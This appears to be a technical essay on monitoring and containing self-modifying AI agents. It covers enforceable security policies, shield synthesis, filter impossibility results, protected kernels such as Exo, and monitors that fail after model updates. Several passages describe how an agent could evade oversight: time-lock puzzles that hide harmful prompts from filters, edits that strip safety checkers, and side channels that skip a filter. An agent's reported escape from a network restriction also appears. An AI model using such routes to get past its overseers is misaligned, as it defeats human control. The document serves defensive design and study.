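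The company's list is a third kind of limit, which allows only certain actions. It may do little to limit the quantity of information. If the list has 16 entries and the agent takes a thousand actions a day, its choices alone can carry 4,000 bits a day. If one of the entries is "send a message", the agent can also put any text in the message. Restrictions on network access similarly allow only certain connections. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had got past a network restriction during a training run.

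### What a monitor can enforce

Lists and filters check one action at a time. A monitor that records earlier actions can enforce more complicated rules, and *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which ones. The paper considers monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it when its next step would break the rule. Such a monitor has information only about the current run and cannot predict what the program would do later, so it cannot allow a violation on the assumption that a later step will repair it.

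It follows that the monitor can enforce only safety properties. In a safety property, every violation becomes visible after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo it. If $P(\sigma)$ means that the run $\sigma$ obeys the rule, then

$$\neg P(\sigma) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \neg P(\sigma_{\le i}\,\tau),$$

where $\sigma_{\le i}$ is the first $i$ steps of the run and $\tau$ is any continuation.

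A monitor can enforce the rule "send no message after reading a file" by stopping the program. It needs to keep track only of whether the program has read a file, and if it has, the monitor stops the program at its next attempt to send. The monitor cannot enforce "every customer who pays receives the service" this way, because the service may still come at any moment after the payment, so no step definitely breaks the rule. Stopping the program would only ensure that the customer gets nothing. The monitor can enforce the weaker rule that, after a payment, the program does nothing else until it has provided the service.

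A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. For example, it cannot enforce a rule that nobody waits more than ten seconds for a file, because time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program. Schneider notes that the same limit becomes enforceable if it counts the program's steps instead of seconds.

Secrecy is important to the company but harder to enforce. Whether a message reveals something about the payroll depends on whether the agent would have sent a different message if the salaries had been different. A monitor observes only one run, so it cannot compare that run with those in which the salaries differ. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as blocking every message after the agent opens the payroll file, but this also blocks many harmless messages.

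A monitor can do more if it may also hold actions back or insert actions of its own. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), describe a monitor that queues actions while reporting to the program that they have succeeded. The monitor releases the queued actions once they together satisfy the rule. Databases handle transactions similarly.

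Suppose a rule requires any program that acts to eventually write an audit record. A monitor that can only stop the program cannot enforce this rule, because the program could always still write the record later. A monitor with a queue can enforce it by holding the program's outputs until the record arrives. If the record never arrives, the program has no effect on the outside world, which also satisfies the rule.

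Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved that such monitors can enforce what they call renewal properties, if doing nothing is acceptable and the monitor can compute whether a finite run obeys the property. An endless run obeys a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. All safety properties are renewal properties, as are some other properties. The payment rule becomes enforceable if the program deals with one customer at a time, since the monitor can hold each payment until the service follows. If customers overlap, there may never be a moment when everyone who has paid has been served, and the monitor might hold the queue forever.

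The method works only for actions that the monitor can convincingly pretend to carry out. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide that the program should not have sent it. An agent that deals with customers, suppliers and websites takes many such actions, so a queue protects the agent less than it protects a database.

### Building a shield

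Some systems, such as traffic lights, cannot wait for a queue because they must produce an output at every moment. Stopping a traffic light's controller would leave the crossing without signals. For such systems, *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to build shields, which are monitors that replace an unsafe output with a safe one in the same step. The system and its shield together must always obey the rules, and the shield should change the system's outputs only when necessary and as little as possible.

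One example is a crossing between a highway and a farm road, each with a light that is red or green. The controller receives a signal when an emergency vehicle approaches. It may also use traffic sensors, pedestrian buttons and weather data, and these inputs can make the controller too complicated to verify. The shield enforces only three rules: the two lights are never green together, both are red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green never passes from one road to the other without a step in which both are red.

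The engineers first turn these rules into a specification that a machine can follow. It has three safe states, according to which light is green, and an error state. The permitted outputs are:

| Current state | No emergency vehicle | Emergency vehicle approaching |
|---|---|---|
| Both red | Both red, highway green, or farm road green | Both red |
| Highway green | Highway green or both red | Both red |
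| Farm road green | Farm road green or both red | Both red |

Any other output leads to the error state.

The next step treats the specification as a game between the environment and the shield. In each round, the environment chooses the input and the shield then chooses the output, which together determine the next state. The shield wins if the game never reaches the error state. The winning region is the set of states from which the shield can win whatever the environment does. To find it, one starts with the set $S$ of safe states and repeatedly removes every state in which some input leaves the shield without a good reply:

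$$W_0 = S, \qquad W_{i+1} = \{\, q \in W_i : \forall x\ \exists y\ \ \delta(q,x,y) \in W_i \,\}.$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is an output, and $\delta(q,x,y)$ is the state that follows $q$. Since there are finitely many states, the removals eventually stop, and the remaining states are the winning region.

In the traffic example there is nothing to remove, because "both red" is a permitted output in every state. The shield then passes on any output that stays in the region and replaces any that would leave it. For instance, if the highway is green and the controller suddenly gives green to the farm road, the shield can show red to both.

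The winning region matters more if the engineers add a rule that a green light for the farm road must last at least two steps. When the farm road has just turned green, no rule is broken yet, but if an emergency vehicle approaches in the next step, one rule requires red and another requires green. The calculation removes this state from the winning region, so the shield has to block the output that leads to it. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2016) accordingly defines a wrong output as one after which the environment can force a violation. In this example the farm road never gets a green light, and the engineers could infer from this that their rules conflict.

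Choosing the replacement can be difficult even when the rules are consistent. If the farm road is green and the controller outputs green for both roads, the shield could keep the farm road green or show red to both. It cannot determine which of these a correct controller would have output. The construction by Bloem and colleagues tracks both possibilities until later outputs distinguish them. It also lets the shield deviate for at most $k$ consecutive steps after an error, if the controller makes no further error during that time.

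Such a limit is not always possible. Humphrey and colleagues describe a drone that must leave a restricted zone within two time steps. When the operator's planning software orders it to stay longer, the shield sends it out. The software continues as if the drone were still inside, so its next command may name a place that the drone cannot reach directly, and the shield has to intervene again. This can go on indefinitely. Their alternative shield always enforces the rules and returns control as soon as it can, though the delay depends partly on the commands it receives.

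The calculation of the winning region does not depend on how the traffic controller works. The shield takes the controller's output as another input and always determines the final output, so the rules hold whether the controller is sound, faulty or malicious. Bloem and colleagues call a shield generic if it works with every design that has a given set of known properties. If that set is empty, the shield works with any design. They suggest that inspectors could certify a small shield instead of a large system, and note that a generic shield is more robust to changes in the design. This makes shields attractive for self-modifying systems, provided that the system cannot alter the shield and that the shield's other assumptions still hold after the system changes.

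### Missing rules and wrong models

The rules a shield enforces may not be the ones people need. The traffic shield would accept a controller that kept both lights red forever. A rule that each road must eventually get a green light would exclude this, but that rule is not a safety property. Rules can also conflict in unforeseen ways. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Singapore, where one official driving handbook advises drivers to leave a metre when passing a parked vehicle, while another forbids them to cross a double white line. On a narrow road, a shield that enforced both rules would make a car wait behind a badly parked vehicle.

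It is also easy to leave gaps when translating a rule into something a monitor can check. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them buried deep in the system, and that the definition of "send" has to include every one. If the company's agent can use a tool that uploads error reports, a rule about email does not stop it from sending text to outsiders. The proof that the monitor enforces its rule would still be correct, but the rule would not cover every channel the company meant to block.

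The guarantee also depends on a model of the environment. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues write that provable guarantees "relate to the model and not the actual system". If the sensor at the crossing fails to detect an ambulance, the shield may let cross traffic continue without breaking any rule in its specification. The engineers could also make the farm road's two-step green light possible again by assuming that no emergency vehicle ever approaches just after the light turns green, but the guarantee would then fail the first time one did.

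Safety components can also affect each other through the physical world. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe an autonomous vehicle with a planner that chose its path and a controller that limited steering at low speed. A separate safety system braked when the vehicle strayed too far from the path and too close to an obstacle. On a sharp turn, the steering limit made the vehicle stray, the safety system braked, and the lower speed tightened the steering limit further, which could leave the vehicle stuck in the middle of an intersection. Each component was simple and worked as intended, so checking them separately would not have revealed the problem.

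### Harm that a filter cannot recognise

A filter can block harmful messages or plans only if it can identify them, which is harder than checking whether two lights are both green. Two theoretical results suggest that this is not always possible.

Alfonseca and colleagues base their argument on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this correctly for all programs and inputs. Suppose a perfect harm checker could always determine whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. For any program $T$ and input $I$, one could write a new program that runs $T$ on $I$ and then does something harmful. The new program harms people if and only if $T$ finishes, so a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem and therefore cannot exist. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence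 could run any program, and conclude that nobody can compute whether to contain it.

The proof is sound, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, objects that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers need to know about particular ones. Similarly, people have proved Pythagoras' theorem even though no method can decide every mathematical statement. Engineers can also write programs that are easy to verify, and they can design an AI system so that it does not run arbitrary subroutines. This objection is less reassuring for an agent whose job includes writing and running new code, although such an agent could still work in a restricted programming language.

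The theorem also rules out only a checker that never wrongly accepts or rejects a program. A checker that rejects every program it cannot prove harmless may reject many harmless programs, but it need not accept any harmful ones. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate solutions are possible and expect their error rate to be arbitrarily small but above zero. Some or all of those errors could be false alarms.

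Moreover, a monitor only needs to recognise a harmful action when a program attempts it, not predict it in advance. In the proof, the program runs $T$ and then takes an explicitly harmful action. A monitor that blocks this action contains the program completely without having to determine whether $T$ finishes. This is why the traffic shield can work even when nobody understands the controller it surrounds. The second result concerns the monitor's ability to recognise harmful actions.

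*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers a filter that reads prompts before they reach a language model. The filter must run much faster than the model and accept nearly all innocent prompts. The filter's developers can try prompts on the model but cannot see its internal workings. The paper proves that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for which no such filter can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

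The proof hides a harmful instruction behind a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. A well-known puzzle asks for

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n, \qquad n = pq,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are large secret primes. Someone who knows the primes can reduce the exponent and find the answer quickly. As far as anyone knows, everyone else has to square a number $t$ times in succession, and using more computers does not help. If $t$ is chosen suitably, the model has time to solve the puzzle and recover the instruction, while the filter does not. To the filter, the prompt looks like any other.

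The theorem therefore depends on the existence of time-lock puzzles and on the filter being weaker than the model. Ball and colleagues argue that a weaker filter is a realistic assumption, because a filter as capable as the model would need about as much compute and could simply replace it. They also prove versions for much stronger filters, in which the model shares a secret key with the attacker who writes the harmful prompts or publishes a key for the attacker to use. Those versions need weaker cryptographic assumptions but require the model to cooperate with the attacker.

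For filters on outputs, they prove that for any model there is a second model whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's outputs, even if the filter has more time than the model. This result depends heavily on how they define harm. In the proof, an output is harmful because of the solution to a puzzle that no efficient program could solve, and they assume that the environment responds to that solution. Some real outputs, such as a business plan that subtly excludes certain clients, may have consequences that are very hard to foresee, but it is much less clear that real harms are as hard to find as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle.

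Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proofs are contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have caused real losses before. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network, which exploited a flaw that had once seemed theoretical. That is a good reason not to promise that a filter will work with every untrusted model. But they also conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, which does not follow for every model. Their theorem shows that some models defeat every fast filter, but the company's model may not be one of them. The theorem also gives no estimate of how often ordinary filters fail.

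The condition that innocent prompts be sufficiently varied also matters in practice. Free text has plenty of room for an encrypted instruction because there are so many natural ways to write a request. A filter that rewrites each prompt might destroy the hidden instruction. Ball and colleagues prove that this fails too if the instruction can survive the rewriting, but the proof relies on a watermark, a hidden mark in text, that withstands those edits. If a channel carries only a few messages, each chosen from a fixed set of eight, there is hardly any room to hide anything. The theorem does not apply to such a channel, and the company can check all eight messages by hand, but an agent limited to them could do very little of the software work the company wanted it for.

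## Keeping the checks where the system cannot rewrite them

A list or a shield provides its guarantee only while it remains unchanged. An agent that can edit its filter can end that guarantee with a single change, so the natural precaution is to keep the filter where the agent cannot write to it. Computer security specialists have studied how to do this since the early 1970s, when they were worried about dishonest users.

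### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Anyone who could write programs on such a machine might alter its operating system and switch off the security controls. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended building these systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device. The monitor looks up each attempt in a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use. In the company's table, the agent's row might let it read and write its own prompts but only read the filter's list.

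The monitor has to be tamper-proof, since its decisions cannot be trusted if a program can alter it. It must also always be invoked. Anderson reasoned that if some programs may skip the monitor, they are part of the security apparatus too, and people have to protect and verify them. Finally, the monitor must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise they have no basis for certifying the system.

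The GCOS III operating system failed on all three counts. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs called on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with this confinement switched off. Even if the operating system itself is treated as the monitor, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which Anderson considered far too many to verify. People had also broken into it several times, though a failed break-in would not have shown whether it was secure.

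Self-modification makes each requirement harder to meet. If an agent can edit its monitor, the monitor is not tamper-proof, even if the agent means no harm. Removing the agent's write access to the monitor solves this problem.

It is harder to ensure that the monitor is always invoked, because the agent can bypass the monitor without changing it. For example, the company's agent might write a tool that sends data to a website without going through the filter. If the filter runs only when the agent's own code calls it, the agent can also delete the call. The network must therefore be reachable only through the filter, whatever tools the agent writes.

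Self-modification also gives people more to verify. If the agent can edit its monitor, they would have to verify the monitor again after every edit instead of just once. By Anderson's reasoning about programs that skip the monitor, any part of the agent that can change or bypass the monitor belongs to the security apparatus, so it must be verified too. If the agent can rewrite everything, people would have to verify the whole agent, including a language model that nobody knows how to verify completely.

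### Safety rules inside rewritable source

Could the agent's own source code contain a rule that it must never remove its checkers? Zhang and colleagues argue that no such rule is unconditionally safe if the program can rewrite all of its source. They consider an idealised program that can reconstruct its complete source code $e$. At each stage it simulates itself for at most $T$ steps, evaluates the result and writes a successor:

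$$e' = M(V(f_T(e))).$$

Here $f_T$ is the simulation, $V$ is the evaluator and $M$ is the modifier. The source contains an engine that runs this cycle, parameters that specify $M$, $V$ and $T$, and a payload, which is space for anything else. A sequence of changes is viable if every version except possibly the last can still run the cycle.

Their theorem states that, from any such program, some viable sequence of changes leads to every possible source text. It also states that some viable sequence rewrites each part of the program. The proof has four steps:

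1. If the program changes only its payload and updates its description of itself to match, the engine stays intact and the successor can still run the cycle. The same is true if it replaces $M$ and $V$ with other functions that always finish.
2. Let $V$ accept everything, and let $M$ replace the payload with the next string in a list of all strings, shortest first. Any text $t$ comes up after finitely many steps, so the program eventually holds $t$ as stored data.
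3. Now let $M$ be the function that outputs $t$ whatever it receives. The next successor is $t$.
4. The engine cannot safely overwrite the code it is running. But the program can store a new engine in its payload, pass control to it, and then overwrite the old one.

A safety rule is part of the system's source code, so some viable sequence of changes removes it. An evaluator that rejects such changes gives only conditional protection, because it is also in the source code and a viable sequence can replace it first. Zhang and colleagues conclude that unconditional protection needs a boundary outside the program, such as an external runtime, hardware or an institution.

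The theorem does not give a probability that any of this will happen. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a real evaluator limits which changes the program makes, but maintain that it does not limit which texts are reachable in principle.

Even the claim about reachability is too strong as stated. By the paper's definition, a program computes its successor with its stored $M$ and $V$, so it has only one possible successor. A program whose stored $M$ always returns the source unchanged will never reach any other text. The proof avoids this by substituting a different $M$ and $V$ in steps 2 and 3. If $M$ can be chosen freely, step 3 alone reaches any text immediately, and the enumeration in step 2 is unnecessary. The argument therefore shows that the source format does not prevent a rule from being removed. Whether a particular program ever removes the rule depends on its $M$ and $V$, and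 a program that never accepts a change to the rule, the modifier or the evaluator will keep all three.

The conclusion is still relevant to agents built on language models. The model chooses edits in response to inputs that nobody can list in advance, and nobody has proved that it rejects every edit that would remove a safety rule. If each edit independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of removing the rule, the rule would have about a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 edits but less than a 1% chance of surviving 50,000. The real chance that an edit removes the rule could be much lower if the agent has reason to keep it, but an owner who puts the rule outside the agent's write access doesn't need to estimate that chance.

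Zhang and colleagues recommend giving people a veto over self-modifications and keeping the equipment that enforces it physically and administratively outside the system's write access. They describe human and institutional oversight as the only natural boundary at present. This seems too pessimistic about software, because their own result also allows for an external runtime, and at least two recent systems have one.

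### How Exo protects its history and its gate

Exo, which Krentsel and colleagues released in 2026, lets an agent rewrite its prompts, tools and memory handling during a job, while the model's weights stay fixed. A faulty edit may disable the agent along with the code it needs to repair itself, and an edit may also erase the record of what the agent has done. Exo therefore separates an editable policy layer from a mechanism, $K$, that the policy layer cannot edit.

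The state of the system at step $t$ has three parts:

$$s_t = (d_t, e_t, \pi_t).$$

Here $d_t$ is the stored data, including the history, memory and saved work. The working environment, with its files and running processes, is $e_t$, and the active version of the policy layer is $\pi_t$. The agent chooses an operation $a_t$, and $K$ applies it:

$$s_{t+1} = K(s_t, a_t).$$

$K$ enforces a rule about history. Let $H(d)$ be the record of messages, tool calls with their results, and replacements of the policy layer. The rule is

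$$H(d_t) \preceq H(d_{t+1}),$$

which means that the earlier record is the beginning of the later one. A record with entries A and B may become A, B, C, but it may not become A, C. For memory and saved work the rule is looser. The agent can change them, but $K$ keeps the old versions.

When the agent proposes a new policy layer $\pi'$, a modification gate $G$, called the guardian, decides whether $K$ installs it. $K$ installs $\pi'$ as the next active version $\pi_{t+1}$ if $G(s_t,\pi')$ is 1, and keeps the current version $\pi_t$ active if it is 0.

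Krentsel and colleagues prove by induction that these protections survive any edit to the policy layer. They show that after any number of operations, the current history still begins with the original history, and the active policy layer is either the original or one that the guardian accepted.

At $n = 0$ nothing has happened yet, so the claim is true. Now assume that it is true after $n$ operations and consider the next one. If the agent acts in the working environment or updates its data, $K$ may add to the history but cannot delete from it, and the policy layer stays the same. If the agent requests a replacement, $K$ either keeps the current version or installs one that the guardian has accepted, and it adds the event to the history. In every case

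$$H(d_0) \preceq H(d_n) \preceq H(d_{n+1}),$$

so the claim is true after $n+1$ operations as well. The agent cannot edit $K$, so the same reasoning applies to the operation after that.

The argument also works for other properties. If the original policy layer has some property $C$, and the guardian accepts only versions that have $C$, then it is an invariant that every version has $C$ when $K$ installs it.

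The proof does not depend on the agent's abilities or intentions. Rewriting the policy layer can change which operations the agent chooses, but the proof covers every operation it could choose. A rule inside rewritable source lacks this advantage, because an edit may change the evaluator that checks the next edit.

The proof assumes that every operation on protected state goes through $K$ and that the agent cannot edit $K$. These are Anderson's requirements that the monitor always be invoked and be tamper-proof. The proof doesn't apply if the agent has direct access to the storage or an administrator's right to delete files. Krentsel and colleagues warn that Exo's development configuration, in which the agent can write almost anywhere, does not enforce these restrictions. A company that kept that configuration after trying Exo would have no protection.

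### What Exo's proof leaves open

The guarantee about new versions is only as strong as the guardian's checks, and Exo's default guardian checks only that the new version builds, meaning that its code can be turned into a working program. A version can build and still do its job badly or send the payroll to a stranger. If the company put its three checkers in the policy layer, a successor without any checkers would still build, and the guardian would install it. The history would record the replacement, which would help an investigator but would not stop the next harmful action.

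A successor can also hang and stop doing work without breaking either rule, since the history is intact and the guardian accepted the new version. Krentsel and colleagues note that recovery then requires something independent of the agent that can stop it and start a fallback. Exo can separately restore earlier versions of the policy layer and the working environment, but it cannot undo actions such as sending an email.

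The guardian checks only replacements of the policy layer. An agent can write a lesson into its memory with no gate checking it first, and the lesson may change its later behaviour as much as new code would. The history rule and the old copies help people find and undo such a change. To gate every self-modification, an owner would have to extend the guardian to memory.

Krentsel and colleagues suggest more elaborate guardians, in which a language model inspects the new code, the new version is tested in a copy of the environment, or a person approves it. Later sections discuss statistical tests and proofs that a guardian could also use. These additions make it harder to meet Anderson's third requirement, that the monitor be small enough to verify. If the guardian relies on a language model's judgement, that model becomes part of the monitor, and people cannot analyse it as they would a short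 program.

Exo's core runtime is already fairly large, with about 20,000 lines of code, while the policy layer that the agent starts with has about 1,000. Not all of the runtime is protected mechanism, so the part that people must verify may be smaller. But any other runtime code that could alter the history or skip the guardian is also part of the security apparatus, unless something confines it. Exo is probably much smaller than GCOS III, although lines of code and machine instructions are different units. Krentsel and colleagues call the protected layer minimal because it has few functions, but those functions can still take a lot of code. Their proof shows that a mechanism that obeys the two rules preserves the history and the gate, but people still have to check that the code obeys them.

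### The kernel of the Infinity Machine

The Infinity Machine, the research agent with narrow write access, has a protected kernel that the agent cannot edit. Its developer's rule is that the agent may edit anything it could have a legitimate reason to change, but nothing that would let it change its own score. The kernel therefore holds the scoring programs, the archive of earlier versions, the spending limits and the gate that modifications must pass. It also records the agents' tool calls directly instead of relying on their reports. The agent may edit its prompts, tools, skills and notes, and even its procedure for proposing edits.

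The gate is much stricter than Exo's default guardian. A proposed edit may change at most twelve files, all of them in the editable part. The kernel then runs the new version on two sets of tasks. It rejects the edit if the score on either set falls by more than 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, or if the new version costs more than 1.5 times as much as the current one. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the kernel holds the edit for a person to review, since such a large improvement may mean something is wrong with the test.

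These checks give more information about a successor than a successful build does. But they measure performance and cost, so a successor that solved its tasks well could pass even if it had dropped a safety instruction from its prompt. Neither system has a general test of whether a successor is safe, so each system's owner would have to add one.

### How much to put in the kernel

A larger kernel protects more. If the company's kernel contains only the vote counter, the agent cannot change how the votes are counted, but it can replace all three checkers with programs that always vote "safe". If the kernel also contains the checkers, the agent cannot replace them.

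A larger kernel is harder to verify. Suppose review leaves an average of one serious fault per 10,000 lines, scattered at random. A 1,000-line kernel then has about a 90% chance of containing no serious fault, while a 20,000-line kernel has about a 14% chance. Real faults are not scattered so evenly, but a larger kernel is still generally more likely to contain one that review missed.

A larger kernel also prevents more improvements. The Infinity Machine's kernel chooses a search strategy for each run from a list that the agent cannot edit. In the first 16 runs, one strategy earned an average reward of 0.4 over five attempts, and the others earned nothing in the remaining eleven. The person running the system had to rewrite the list by hand for mathematics and machine learning. The first mathematics session afterwards produced one of the system's four new results in quantum information. *Infinity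 Machine* has no controlled comparison, so the new list may not be the reason. It seems clear, though, that the strategy list needed less protection than the scoring programs. The planned next step is to let the system propose its own strategies through the gate.

Exo's results show that letting an agent edit its policy layer can save money. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday applications, Krentsel and colleagues compared two agents that started with the same policy layer, only one of which could edit it. Both passed 96.9% of the tasks held back for testing, but the agent that could edit spent 61% less on model use per task. It had built tools for looking up documentation and had changed what it put into the model's input at each step. A kernel that fixed the contents of that input would have prevented some of these savings, but an agent that can change the input can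 also leave out a safety warning.

Intermediate designs are possible. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which an agent may replace only certain functions, each with fixed types of input and output. In other systems, the agent may rewrite the main loop that decides when to act, recover or stop. Some designs also let it swap basic services such as memory storage. Fixed input and output types make each replacement easier to check, but the paper warns that matching them does not show that a replacement is safe. For example, the kernel could require every checker to accept an action as input and return "safe" or "unsafe", and a program that always returned "safe" would comply.

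Wei and colleagues allow an agent to revise its internal critics and provisional checks, but not the final scoring or the records that determine the result. The company could let its agent improve a preliminary checker while the kernel keeps the panel whose vote decides. It could also let the agent add checkers that can only block actions. For a given set of actions, extra vetoes cannot increase the number of misses, so the kernel needs to contain only the rule that these vetoes count, not the new checkers. Krentsel and colleagues suggest something similar for guardians. The agent could propose extra tests when it discovers failures, but changes to the acceptance criteria would need independent authorisation.

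I think this is the most promising compromise, because the part that people must verify stays small while the agent can still strengthen its checks.

 It does not prevent the protected panel from becoming outdated as the agent changes.

### Mistakes inside a fixed kernel

An agent that cannot change its kernel cannot correct the kernel's mistakes, even if it notices them. The induction holds for bad rules as well as good ones. If the filter's list wrongly permits a tool that leaks data, every successor inherits the permission, and a more capable successor may find more ways to misuse it. The Infinity Machine's kernel had faults of this kind. Two of its components missed the records of the first 16 runs, so no lessons from those runs reached the system's memory until the operator fixed the fault. A fixed memory limit also made the kernel abort the evaluation of a valid solution.

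The kernel is fixed only for the agent, so people can still revise it from outside, as the Infinity Machine's operator did repeatedly. Agents without write access can help by reporting problems, and two of them reported that a checking program supplied with their task kept crashing. Outside revision works well for mistakes that somebody notices, but less well for a rule that is too permissive, because such a rule causes no crashes or complaints.

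Anyone who can revise the kernel can also weaken it, so the company has to trust their tools and procedures too. Anderson asked that the compilers used to build security software be free of hidden flaws, or that people check their output independently. Exo's proof covers only one fixed $K$, so anyone who replaces $K$ must show that the new mechanism obeys the same rules and keeps the old history. People must verify the kernel again after each revision, which is another reason to prefer a small one.

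The people outside may also depend on the same technology as the agent inside. The developer of the Infinity Machine wrote its harness and task verifiers with help from Claude, Anthropic's language model, and versions of Claude also ran as the system's agents. Using a coding assistant directed by a person does not give the running agent write access to the kernel. But the assistant may share the agent's blind spots, and a person who relies on it to find faults in the kernel may miss the same faults it does. The boundary would be weaker still if the company's agent drafted changes to its own kernel and a busy employee approved them without reading them.

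## How an untouched monitor fails when the system behind it changes

Suppose the company moves its three checkers, along with the vote counter and the filter, into a protected kernel, so that no successor can edit them. They can still stop being effective as the agent changes, just as a smoke alarm on the ground floor no longer covers the stove after a family moves its kitchen upstairs. A monitor's effectiveness depends on the path the agent's data takes, how the agent behaves, which situations it gets into and how much it remembers. Self-modification can change any of these without altering the monitor.

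### Information that no longer reaches the decision

Monitors for language-model agents usually read particular fields in the messages and tool calls passed along by the framework, the ordinary software around the model. If the important text moves to another field, the monitor keeps running and finds nothing wrong. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) reports 18 confirmed failures, from 11 groups of software projects, in which safety evidence did not reach the decision that needed it.

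One such failure occurred in NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safety checks to language-model applications. A detector found a forbidden pattern in the output and reported a match, but the framework let the output through because nothing connected that report to the decision to block. The developers fixed the problem by adding the missing connection.

Liao confirmed each case by testing the version just before a public repair and the repaired version. The test placed a harmless marker, such as the name of a forbidden tool, only in the part of the data that the repair concerned. It then checked whether the monitor received the marker and, where the case involved a decision such as blocking, whether that decision followed. A case counted only if the old version failed and the repaired one passed. In the NeMo case, the faulty version would have passed a test that looked only for a match.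 Ordinary functional tests also passed in the five cases where Liao compared kinds of test.

Liao sorts the cases by the first broken link between the evidence and the decision:

| Family | What goes wrong | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | The evidence is in a different object or field from the one the monitor reads | 5 |
| Adapter | The monitor detects the problem, but its result does not lead to any action | 5 |
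| Authority | Several fields describe the same event, and the monitor relies on the wrong one | 4 |
| Surface | A new kind of input or output, such as images or live streams, escapes the check | 4 |

In 14 of the 18 cases, the failure affected how a rule was enforced, for example by letting a tool run past the point where it should have stopped. An agent that edits its own orchestration code could cause similar failures by accident. If the company's agent started sending reports as screenshots, a filter that reads only text would let them through.

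However, people developed these frameworks, and none of the cases involved a self-modifying system. Each case shows only a faulty version and its repair, not that an earlier version had worked, so the study cannot establish that a change broke the monitor. The study also doesn't show how common such failures are, because Liao chose cases that could be reproduced reliably. A random sample of 55 code changes contained no confirmed case, and a later search of 300 recent proposed changes found one, with three still unresolved. Both searches were for repairs, so they give little idea of how many failures nobody has noticed.

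Information can also move inside a model. An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a neural network as it processes a prompt. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained such monitors on two fairly small open models, froze the monitors, and updated the models in up to twelve ways. Duan measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen positive example, such as a harmful prompt, above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

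Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in about 1% to 3% of tests. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, did so in 43% to 54%. It also left the AUC below 0.70 in 13.75% of tests, and Duan counted those monitors as unusable. Monitors for private information degraded the most.

A small drop in AUC can hide a larger practical loss. The median AUC of the monitor that detects high-stakes requests fell by only 0.014 across all updates. But when Duan set the threshold to allow 1% false alarms, the median share of those requests it caught fell by almost 12 percentage points.

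Unlike Liao's cases, these tests show monitors that worked before an update and failed after it. They are also closer to self-modification, because a system that fine-tunes itself changes its weights in the same general way. The damage was often easy to repair. Retrained monitors recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information was still in the model but in a shifted form. Duan also realigned the new activations with the old ones without labelled examples, which repaired all 111 stale monitors in that part of the study. The owner of a self-modifying system could do the same, but only if someone knows when the weights have changed.

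### A shield that relies on the controller

The traffic-light shield described earlier enforces its rules whatever the controller does. But the general construction by Bloem and colleagues also lets engineers rely on what they already know about the controller. They can divide the rules $\varphi$ into a set $\varphi^v$, which they have verified that the controller obeys, and the remaining rules. If $D$ is the controller, $S$ is the shield, and $D \circ S$ is the two working together, the guarantee is

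$$D \models \varphi^v \;\Rightarrow\; (D \circ S) \models \varphi,$$

where $\models$ means "obeys". The guarantee does not cover a controller that breaks a rule in $\varphi^v$, and the construction uses this gap to make the shield smaller. It adds one bit of memory, which switches on when the controller breaks an assumed rule or reaches a state from which the environment could force it to. The bit never switches off again. While it is on, the construction treats every state as acceptable, so the shield may output anything.

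Suppose the engineers have correctly proved that the traffic controller's original code always turns both lights red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and they put this rule in $\varphi^v$. The controller later rewrites its timing code, and its successor once leaves the highway light green when an ambulance approaches. From then on, the shield does not have to enforce any rule, including the one against two green lights. It could even replace a correct output with a dangerous one. The shield might happen to keep working, but its correctness is no longer guaranteed, even if the next successor corrects the mistake.

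Engineers can avoid this by leaving $\varphi^v$ empty, as Bloem and colleagues did in all their experiments. The disadvantage is that the shield may be harder to construct. Bloem and colleagues show that the time needed is at most of the order

$$k^2 \cdot 2^{2|R|} \cdot |V|^4 \cdot |R|^2,$$

where $k$ is the number of steps for which the shield may deviate after an error. $|V|$ is the number of states needed to track the assumed rules, and $|R|$ is the number needed for the others. Suppose the other rules need four states and the engineers stop assuming a rule that needs three. Then $|R|$ rises from 4 to 12, $|V|$ falls from 3 to 1, and the bound grows about 7,000-fold. This is only a worst case, and the tool built the traffic shield in a fraction of a second with no assumptions. For a controller that rewrites itself, the extra computation is usually worth it.

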